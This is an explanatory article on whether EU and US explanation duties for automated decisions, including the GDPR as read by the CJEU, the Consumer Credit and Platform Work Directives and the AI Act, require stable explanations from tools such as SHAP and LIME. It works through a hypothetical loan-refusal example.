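# Explanation duties in AI regulation and whether they require stable explanations

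## What explanation duties are and what makes an explanation stable

Explanation duties are legal obligations to give reasons for a decision about a person, or to describe how the system behind such decisions works. European Union law includes them in the AI Act and in its rules on data protection, consumer credit and platform work. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, and some states and cities have added duties for hiring. The models that score applicants are often too complicated for people to identify the reasons for a score directly, so organizations use explanation software. That software can produce different reasons for two nearly identical people, or for the same person when it is run twice.

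A hypothetical bank uses a model to score loan applicants and lends to those who reach 50 points. Maria earns €38,000 a year and has €3,000 in savings. Jonas earns the same, has €3,010 in savings, and matches Maria in everything else the model uses. The bank refuses both. It tells Maria that the main reason was her savings and Jonas that it was his income. Has the bank broken any law?

A lawyer would want to know which duty applies and what caused the difference. Perhaps the explanation software uses random samples and happened to draw different ones for Jonas. Perhaps the model itself treats the two applicants differently at that point. Or perhaps savings and income counted almost equally for both applicants, and a ten-euro difference changed which ranked first, in which case both letters are true. The first would be a fault in the explanation, the second a peculiarity of the model, and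 the third no real problem, and a legal duty might cover only some of them.

### Who explains what to whom

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) sorts explanations by subject and by timing. An explanation can concern the system (what data it uses, its general logic, what the score is for) or one decision (how the bank arrived at Maria's score). The bank can give an explanation before or after it decides. An advance explanation can only describe the system, because there is no decision about Maria yet. The paper allows one exception, for a simple model that the bank discloses in full, from which Maria could work out the reasons for her score ahead of time.

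The paper is better known for concluding that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to information about the system but not to reasons for a specific decision. Case law superseded that conclusion in 2025, when the Court of Justice of the EU held that the person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the ruling. The paper's way of sorting explanations is still useful, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) adds to it who receives the explanation. Under the AI Act, the recipient may be a deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system professionally, such as a bank that has bought its scoring model. The provider, who develops the system or has it developed and markets it under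 its own name, owes the deployer a separate explanation.

| Recipient | What the explanation covers | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | One decision | After it | Reasons for a refusal under Article 86 of the AI Act; a US adverse action notice |
| Affected person | The system's logic | Before any decision | Information under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR |
| Deployer | The system, and how to read its outputs | Before and during use | Instructions for use under the AI Act |
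| Regulator | The whole system | Before it goes on the market | Technical documentation under the AI Act |

The table narrows the stability question, because comparing Maria's explanation with Jonas's makes sense only where each of them has one. A description of the whole system is the same for both, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field's mathematical definitions, concludes that robustness to input changes is not an issue for such explanations. Sovrano and colleagues nonetheless interpret the AI Act as requiring stability under all three duties, including the technical documentation. It is hard to see what stability would mean for the documentation, unless the provider has to report there how stable the individual explanations are.

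### How software produces reasons

A feature attribution explains an output by giving each input a number for its contribution. For Maria, it might give savings −12.00 points and income −11.99. The bank can then turn the largest negative numbers into sentences in its letter. Each contribution is measured against a baseline, such as an average applicant, an applicant with zeros everywhere, or a sample of past customers, and the choice of baseline changes the numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

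SHAP is the feature attribution method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. The calculation starts from the average score. It then reveals Maria's data one input at a time and records how far each revelation moves the expected score. If the inputs interact, the order of revelation matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With $d$ inputs forming the set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the contribution of input $i$ is

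$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The contributions add up exactly to the gap between the average score and Maria's. For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to the input's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the bank's model awards 2 points per €1,000 of savings and 1 point per €1,000 of income, and the average applicant has €9,000 in savings, earns €49,990 and scores 60. Then Maria's savings contribute 2 × (3 − 9) = −12.00, her income contributes 38 − 49.99 = −11.99, and she scores 36.01. Her low savings took 12 points off her score, compared with the average applicant. Few models are this simple. In general, an exact calculation for a model with $d$ inputs needs $2^{d-1}$ subsets for every input, which is 32,768 when there are 16 inputs, so the common versions of SHAP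 estimate the answer from samples.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a different method, LIME. The software generates many cases by randomly altering Maria's, runs the model on each, gives more weight to those closest to hers, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In Maria's case, an extra €1,000 in savings raised the score by about 2 points among simulated applicants close to her. Ribeiro and colleagues want the formula to be accurate near Maria and accept that it may be wrong elsewhere. They also concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even near her, there may be no faithful linear formula.

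Counterfactual explanations don't use contributions. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines one as a statement that certain variables led to the result and that other values, with everything else constant, would have led to a different one. Ideally the change is as small as possible. These statements are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Maria would have got her loan with €10,000 in savings. She would also have got it with an income of €52,000, so she has at least two true counterfactuals, and the bank has to choose which to give her.

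Stability starts to matter to Maria with that last purpose. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes what an applicant assumes when she reads such advice. She assumes that saving more than the suggested amount will not hurt, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is two years older. She may well also assume that people in a similar position would get similar advice. A counterfactual can be formally correct even if all of these assumptions are false, and she cannot tell from the letter whether they hold.

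### Five meanings of "stable"

The literature uses the word "stability" inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues complain that the same property is called "robustness" in one work and "stability" or even "fidelity" in another. At least five different properties go by such names, and a bank's explanations can have one without the others.

| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | In the loan case |
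|---|---|---|---|
| Input stability | The input, slightly | Model and method | Maria and Jonas get nearly the same explanation |
| Rerun reproducibility | Nothing except chance | Case, model and method | The bank runs Maria's case twice and gets the same reasons |
| Retraining stability | The model, after retraining on the same or similar data | Case and method | Maria's reasons survive the next model update |
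| Method agreement | The explanation method | Case and model | SHAP and LIME both put savings first |
| Record consistency | The occasion, or who is asking | The decision | Maria, her lawyer and the regulator all hear the same reasons |

Legal writers and engineers can easily misunderstand each other when they talk about "stable explanations" without saying which of these meanings they intend. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), which works with credit-risk data, uses the word for rerun reproducibility, meaning whether repeated runs on the same individual return the same variables with similar coefficients. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a severe failure of reproducibility. A model denies a loan, with high confidence, to an applicant called Alice. One SHAP run ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the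 loan duration highest. A second run, with the same model and data, ranks three different features highest, namely savings, checking account and credit history.

Hwang and colleagues distinguish this from disagreement between methods and from model multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models that decide or explain individual cases differently. Within model multiplicity, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates retraining the same kind of model from switching to another kind. A tree-based model and a linear one can classify an applicant identically even though their explanations give different reasons.

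Some of these properties are much easier to obtain than others. If the bank files Maria's letter and copies from it whenever anybody asks, it has record consistency, even if the software that produced the reasons was erratic. Fixing the random draws can make reruns match, but another draw might still have produced other reasons. Input stability is harder to achieve because it depends on how the model and the explanation method behave across a range of similar cases. From here on, "stability" means input stability.

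### The formula for input stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the standard measure, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) credits it as the first stability metric for explanations of single predictions. Write $E(x)$ for the explanation of case $x$, as a list of numbers. Look at every other case $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio:

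$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

A large value means that at least one case close to $x$ has a very different explanation relative to the small difference in input. In the linear example, with amounts in thousands of euros, Jonas is 0.01 away from Maria and his savings contribution is −11.98 instead of −12.00. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, and no neighbour of Maria's has a higher one. If the software had given Jonas −2.00 for savings and −21.97 for income, which also add up to his score, the ratio would be about 1,400.

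Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't say what value would be ideal or too large, and use the measure only to compare methods. The value also depends on scale. The linear example gives 0.002 if amounts are in euros instead of thousands of euros. Since nobody can test every neighbour, they search for a bad one with a limited number of tries (40 per case for the slower methods), so their reported values are at best lower bounds on the true worst case. For categorical data, where a slight change may not exist, they compare real cases that are close together.

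Using the maximum is also strict, since one unusual neighbour can determine the result. Subhash and colleagues list alternatives, including an average over the neighbourhood. A regulator setting a threshold would have to choose between protecting the typical applicant and the worst-affected one.

A low ratio does not guarantee matching letters, either. Maria's contributions are −12.00 for savings and −11.99 for income, while Jonas's are −11.98 and −11.99. The numbers barely differ, but the main reason changes from savings to income. The bank's two letters could therefore come from a linear model and an exact SHAP calculation with no randomness. Adverse action notices list reasons rather than numbers, so a test that compares only the numbers can miss the change that applicants see. In their rerun experiments, Hwang and colleagues also find that distances between the numbers understate how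 much the rankings change.

### Unstable decisions and false explanations

If the bank had approved Jonas and refused Maria, the complaint would be about the decision. Any pass mark produces such pairs because some applicants fall just below it. An unstable explanation is a different problem, and it can occur even when the decision is stable. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, an image classifier was given two photographs of a dog that a person could hardly tell apart. It assigned both the same breed, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations were strikingly different.

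SHAP contributions add up to the score. Günther and colleagues point out that if each contribution changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ within some region, the score can therefore change by at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_j$. Stable SHAP values thus imply a stable score, but the score can also be stable when the SHAP values are not, because large changes in individual contributions can cancel out.

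A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and they argue that US law on adverse action notices requires it. If the bank tells every refused applicant that the reason was low income, the explanation never changes, so $L$ is zero everywhere and stability is perfect. But an applicant who earns €52,000 and has €2,000 in savings scores 48.01 in the linear example and is refused even though her income added two points, so the explanation is false for her. This is why Subhash and colleagues want developers to maximize robustness only subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

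Less crude cases are harder to spot. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* warns that LIME runs can agree with each other and still not be close to the model. Günther and colleagues show a heart-disease model for which the SHAP value for age rises steadily across similar patients. A doctor would conclude that the predicted risk rises with age, but for the patient in question it falls. The SHAP values are stable and correctly computed, but the contributions of other features also change with age, and the plot for age doesn't show them. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues examine three established measures, any two of which can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The measures check whether the attributions predict how the score reacts to changes, whether the selected inputs are enough to produce the result, and whether removing those inputs undoes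 it.

A faithful explanation may also have to be unstable. If the model switches from relying on savings to relying on income somewhere between €3,000 and €3,010, an accurate explanation has to switch there too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be more stable than its model depends on its use. An engineer looking for errors needs to see the switch, while someone trying to learn about the thing the model predicts is better off with an explanation that filters out such quirks. Maria fits neither description well, because she wants to know why the bank turned her down, quirks included, but also wants advice that will still work if her finances change by ten euros.

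## The right to explanation in EU data protection, consumer credit and platform work law

If Maria's bank is in the EU, she can ask it for an explanation under the GDPR. Two newer directives, on consumer credit and on platform work, add their own explanation rights, which apply from November and December 2026. None of the three laws mentions stable explanations, so any duty to provide them has to be derived from the wording on what an explanation must contain. For the GDPR, the main guide to that wording is a dispute over a phone contract that reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

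### When the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

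Three other articles require the organization to inform people about these decisions. Article 13 applies when it collects data from them, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when they ask. All three share the same core wording, which requires the organization to disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. Maria would receive the Article 13 information with the application form, before the bank decides. Article 15 is more useful to her because she can invoke it after the refusal.

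None of these articles mentions explaining an individual decision. Recital 71, in the preamble, refers to a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals only help to interpret a law and create no rights on their own. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

Article 22 is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer really reconsiders Maria's application and treats the score as one consideration among several, Article 22 does not apply. Maria may then have no right to information about the logic involved, because the GDPR grants that right "at least" for decisions under Article 22 and leaves open how much further it goes.

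### Credit scores as decisions

Organizations could try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. A credit agency calculates a score and says it decides nothing, while the lender makes the decision and has an employee sign off on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on this kind of division when an applicant who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her.

The CJEU rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. As Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) summarizes the holding in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, calculating the probability that someone will meet their payment commitments is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that probability to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. (An advocate general is a member of the court who proposes an answer before the judges rule.) The judges wanted to close a gap in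 protection, because a lender usually cannot explain a score it has bought, and an agency that had only prepared the lender's decision would owe the applicant nothing.

Whether a lender relies on the score strongly enough is a question of fact, and banks that combine it with much other information may still fall outside the rule. If the rule applies, Maria can send her request to whoever calculated the score. But she may receive one account from the agency and another from the bank. The judgment does not ensure that the two accounts match, and in the next case on credit scoring they contradicted each other.

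### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the courts call CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, formerly Bisnode, had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her, which was her score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this how her score had come about. That decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement,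 considered the duty fulfilled. CK had to sue again at the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine exactly what the agency must give her.

By then the information seemed incorrect as well as insufficient. The score that the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay ten euros a month. The agency had produced two incompatible accounts of her creditworthiness, and at least one of them could not be a faithful account of the refusal. This was a failure of record consistency, unrelated to small input changes. The Vienna court worried that the right of access would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect information undetected.

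### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in case C-203/22, reproduces the resulting list of minimum information:

- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
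- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The agency also had to give CK a list of scores from the six months before hers and the six months after, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this. Richard de la Tour describes the comparison material slightly differently, as at least 25 comparable cases from about the same time, with full details and without anonymization.

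Scoring by intervals keeps the explanation for savings constant within each band but can change it sharply at the boundary. Suppose the bank replaced its linear model with a scorecard that gives 6 points for savings below €3,005 and 14 points for savings from €3,005 to €10,000. Maria, with €3,000, would get 8 points fewer for savings than Jonas, with €3,010. By the measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, with amounts in thousands of euros, their ratio is 8 / 0.01 = 800. For Maria and someone with exactly €3,005, it is 8 / 0.005 = 1,600, which is higher than for the erratic software in the earlier example.

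An organization that followed the expert's list in full would give applicants near the edge of a band exact but very unstable explanations. It would also tell them where the edges are, so Maria could see that the difference between her letter and Jonas's came from the model, and that five more euros would have earned her 8 points.

The comparison cases could also have shown whether the agency applied the same rule to similar people. This was the closest anyone in the case came to proposing a test across people. But the expert wanted to compare scores to check that the disclosed formula was the real one, and nobody proposed comparing the explanations that different people had received.

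### What the CJEU decided

The CJEU began by comparing how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful" and "logic". "Meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, to "relevant" in the Romanian, and to "significant" in the Spanish and Polish. The judges treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the judges adopted both terms.

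The judges then reasoned that when software alone has made a decision, the right's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The organization must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

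To satisfy this duty, an organization must at least enable the person to understand which of their data went into the decision. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the person could not make sense of either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organization from explaining it.

The ruling gives CK some of what the expert wanted for her, in a different form. The formula alone would not have been enough, and the judges did not assess the other items individually. Richard de la Tour had doubted that they should, because applying EU law to a particular dispute is the national court's job. In his view, an organization may voluntarily disclose its formula if it adds an explanation the person can follow. He also thought the explanation should cover the criteria and how the organization weighted them, but the judgment does not explicitly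 require organizations to state the weights.

EU data protection authorities had given similar advice in joint guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, which both the advocate general and the judges cite. The guidelines recommend simple ways of conveying the rationale or the criteria, and suggest general information on the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". This information describes the whole system, so it raises no question of input stability, but it can explain an individual decision poorly. An applicant with a good income and almost no savings learns little about her refusal from being told that income is usually the most important factor. Since the judgment extends the right to the result of the decision, an organization that offers only aggregate weights is probably taking a risk.

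### Checking whether the explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify what the agency told her. Richard de la Tour answered that she must, and proposed that the information be complete enough for her to check its accuracy and to see whether there was "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

The CJEU divided the problem into three parts instead of adopting that test. CK can check whether her personal data are correct by using the general right of access to those data, which is a separate part of Article 15. If the agency withheld the profile it actually sent to the phone operator, she can demand that too, because a profile that an organization generates about someone is also their personal data. If there really were two different results, the agency has to explain the difference as part of the "logic involved".

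Some of the material needed for a check may contain trade secrets or other people's data. The agency must then submit the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule normally excluded access if it would reveal a trade secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the weighing in advance. An official or a judge may therefore be able to compare CK's case with others even when CK cannot.

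### A true counterfactual or a stable explanation?

One paragraph of the judgment seems closer to input stability than the rest. The CJEU said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

The explanation that the CJEU describes resembles a stability test because both start by changing the input. To write that explanation, the bank changes Maria's savings and reports what happens to the decision. A stability test would make the same change but check what happens to the explanation, so a bank can report the effect on the decision perfectly and still fail the test.

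Under the original linear model, Maria and Jonas would each have got a loan with either more savings or more income. If the bank tells Maria about savings and Jonas about income, the two nearly identical applicants receive quite different advice, but each correctly learns how a variation in their data would have changed the result. On its ordinary meaning, then, the passage describes a true counterfactual explanation.

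On a more ambitious reading, "the extent to which" could mean that a single alternative is not enough, and that the bank should describe how the result changes as savings or income rise. As a side effect, explanations would become more stable. A description of what happens between €0 and €20,000 in savings covers both Maria and Jonas, so their letters would have to be much the same. But the judges wrote that the national court "could, inter alia" accept such an explanation, which makes it one way of complying among others. A general duty of stability is hard to derive from an example of what might be enough.

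The words "actually applied" can count against stable explanations. On the scorecard, Maria's points for savings jump at €3,005. A bank that preferred smooth explanations could tell both applicants that more savings gradually improve the score. The two letters would match, but they would misdescribe the procedure, and Maria would not learn how close she was to the next band. If the bank has to choose between matching letters and accurate ones, the judgment favours accurate ones.

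The bank applied only one procedure to Maria's data, so if two SHAP runs with the same baseline disagree about the main reason in her case, at least one ranking is wrong, unless the inputs contributed equally. Poor rerun reproducibility is therefore evidence that some of the bank's explanations do not describe the procedure it applied. Different explanations for Maria and Jonas are much weaker evidence of this, since both can be true. The judgment also gives some support to record consistency, since an agency that has produced two different results has to explain the difference.

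The advocate general's "consistency" does not require input stability. He meant that the method should fit the result in one person's case, and Maria's and Jonas's letters can both pass that test. He also cited recital 71, which is not binding by itself and concerns profiling people accurately and fairly. It calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures in profiling, and one might extend that to the software that explains the profile, arguing that a method with erratic output is not appropriate. One could also argue for input stability from the purpose of contesting decisions, but that would need more than the wording of this judgment.

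### Who would notice

Nobody can detect input instability from a single letter. Maria would also have to see Jonas's letter, but Article 15 gives her access only to information about herself. She could ask the bank what it would have told her if she had had ten euros more, but the judgment gives her no clear right to an answer, because the right covers only the procedure that the bank applied to her real data. She and Jonas could compare letters privately, but only if they met and knew that their finances were nearly identical.

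A data protection authority is much better placed. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its tasks, so it could presumably require the bank to explain thousands of slightly altered applications. It would still need an infringement to act on. If the tests showed that the explanations were false for some applicants, the authority could rely on the words "actually applied". If they showed only that true explanations varied a lot between similar applications, it is not clear which provision the bank would have broken.

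Applicants can check reruns and records more easily, by asking twice. Politicians have been negotiating over how freely people may do so.

### Proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. The Commission also sought to settle an old dispute about the contract exception by specifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

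Member states negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, and their first compromise draft, in early 2026, dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by a network of digital rights organizations, welcomed the fact that the proposal was "no longer present". Part of it returned within months, in the compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 22 again begins with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but a recital provides that an organization is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. Where several automated solutions would be equally effective, the organization should use the least intrusive one.

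Neither version would abolish the right to an explanation, and the May text does not amend Article 15. If a broader contract exception led banks to fully automate more decisions, more applicants would have a right to an explanation under C-203/22, but a person would review fewer applications before the decision.

The changes to access requests could matter more to anyone who wants to test explanations. The Commission proposed letting organizations refuse a request when a person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The May text of the Council of the EU instead refers to an abusive intention that the organization can demonstrate, for example when somebody sends many identical requests purely to cause harm. Repeated requests are not automatically excessive under this text, but they may indicate such an intention. A customer could probably ask a bank twice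 and compare the answers. If she asked thirty times to see how often the reasons changed, the bank could point to the repetition as a sign of abuse when dealing with a regulator, even though her motive was sensible.

Workers have used access requests for much more than checking that their data are correct. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) mentions Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights at work. Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU.

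None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that it would make unfounded or excessive access requests easier to refuse. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. Until they reach an agreement, Articles 15 and 22 apply in their present form.

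### Consumer credit and platform work

The two directives cover more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they do not require that software decides alone.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | 25 May 2018 |
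| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to comment, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions that an automated system takes or supports | An oral or written explanation, written reasons for the most serious decisions, and a review | 2 December 2026 |

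Both dates have now passed. But a directive requires member states to pass laws and does not itself impose duties on private companies. If Maria's country has not yet passed its law, she cannot enforce Article 18 against her bank and has to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act contains another right to explanation, which applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide one.

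The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. Maria would no longer have to show that software alone refused her, or that the bank relied heavily on a score produced by someone else.

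Article 18 does not require lenders to give similar consumers similar explanations. It does use the word "risks", which the GDPR provisions on the logic involved do not contain. One risk of a scoring model is that a trivial difference in the data can change the outcome, and a consumer might argue that a lender who knows about this has to mention it. Even if a court agreed, the lender would have to disclose the instability but would not have to fix it. The argument also fits an unstable score better than an unstable explanation, since the risks in question are those of processing the consumer's data.

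The human review may do more for consistency than the wording does. An employee who has to discuss the refusal with Maria needs reasons that hold up when she questions them. If the letter gives her savings as the reason, but the employee runs the software again and gives her income, Maria can object that the explanation has changed.

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Before the directive, drivers had to rely on the GDPR and show that no human had been meaningfully involved in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, after finding that the human involvement was largely symbolic. Article 11 of the directive gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated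 system has taken or merely supported. The platform must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons for the decision.

For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and adequately substantiated written reply within two weeks. The worker then has two documents about the same decision, which could easily contradict each other if the platform generates the reasons afresh each time with software that uses random samples. Article 11 does not expressly prohibit such a contradiction, but a second answer that ignored the first would be hard to call substantiated.

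The directive also does not require input stability. Suppose a platform suspends two couriers with nearly identical records, and cites late deliveries to one and cancelled orders to the other. Both statements can be correct and precise. Couriers are more likely than loan applicants to discover such a difference, because workers talk to each other and the directive allows representatives to request reviews on their behalf where national law or practice provides for it. A union that handled many suspensions could compare the written reasons.

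## Explanation duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is mainly a product safety law. It treats AI systems rather like lifts or toys, setting requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling them. Most of its explanation duties are therefore owed by the company that makes a system to the company that uses it. Article 86, however, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The European Parliament added this article fairly late in the negotiations, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position included this right, and whether the Act should contain strong individual rights at all was one of the most disputed questions.

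The strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, the assessment of students, and the pricing of life and health insurance. AI built into products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. If Maria's bank bought its scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both.

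### From the software company to the bank

Article 11 requires the software company to write technical documentation before it sells the system. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, the relevance of the different parameters, the tests the company ran and the metrics it used for accuracy and robustness. The company must also assess which technical measures will help the bank interpret the outputs. If the company had tested how much its explanations change between similar applicants, it could include the results in this documentation, but Annex IV does not require that test.

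Among Annex III systems, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric ones, according to recital 43 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. A company that sells credit-scoring software assesses itself, so nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the sale, though an authority can ask for it later.

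Article 13 requires the company to make the system transparent enough for the bank "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to give the bank instructions for use. The instructions must give the levels of accuracy and robustness that the company tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its outputs. The words "where applicable" suggest that a high-risk system need not have an explanation function, so the bank may have to add one.

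Under Article 14, which covers human oversight, the employees who supervise the system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly with the tools available, avoid trusting the output too much, and override it.

None of these articles mentions stable explanations, but they rule out some unstable ones. A loan officer might open two files and see that the main reason for the score is savings for Maria but income for Jonas. If the difference comes from a random draw in the explanation software, the officer cannot interpret the scores correctly from what is on the screen, and the system has a problem under Articles 13 and 14. But if it arises because the model is a scorecard that gives more points once savings reach €3,005, the officer needs to see that, because noticing odd behaviour is part of the job. Software that smoothed the two explanations until they matched would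 hide the jump and make oversight worse.

A duty to disclose instability is easier to derive from Article 13 than a duty to remove it. If the software company knows that a ten-euro difference often changes the main reason, instructions that omit this hardly enable the bank to interpret the output. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards, which state how far an explanation holds, could help with some of the AI Act's transparency duties.

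### What Maria can ask the bank

Article 86 entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. They must cover the part that the AI system played in the procedure, as well as "the main elements of the decision taken". Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system that Annex III lists. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, do not count.
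- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No exception or restriction in EU law, or in national law that complies with it, applies to the use of the system.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

It is uncertain how much the bank must have relied on the score for Article 86 to apply. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, whereas recital 171, which helps to interpret it, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner favour a broad reading that covers any use capable of materially influencing the result. They argue that Article 86 would add nothing if it reached no further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU had already extended to some credit scores.

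They also consider whether a deployer could avoid the duty to explain by relying on Article 6(3), under which a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions. In their view, Article 86 does not apply if this exemption already holds for the provider. But a bank that uses a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty by claiming that it used the system only for a minor purpose.

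The rule about other EU law matters most for Maria. The European consumer organization BEUC says in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR right to an explanation does. If a human took part in the decision and the GDPR right does not apply, the Consumer Credit Directive may cover Maria instead, once her country has put it into national law. Article 86 therefore adds little for her, except perhaps an account of the score's role in the bank's procedure, such as whether the loan officer was free to depart from the score.

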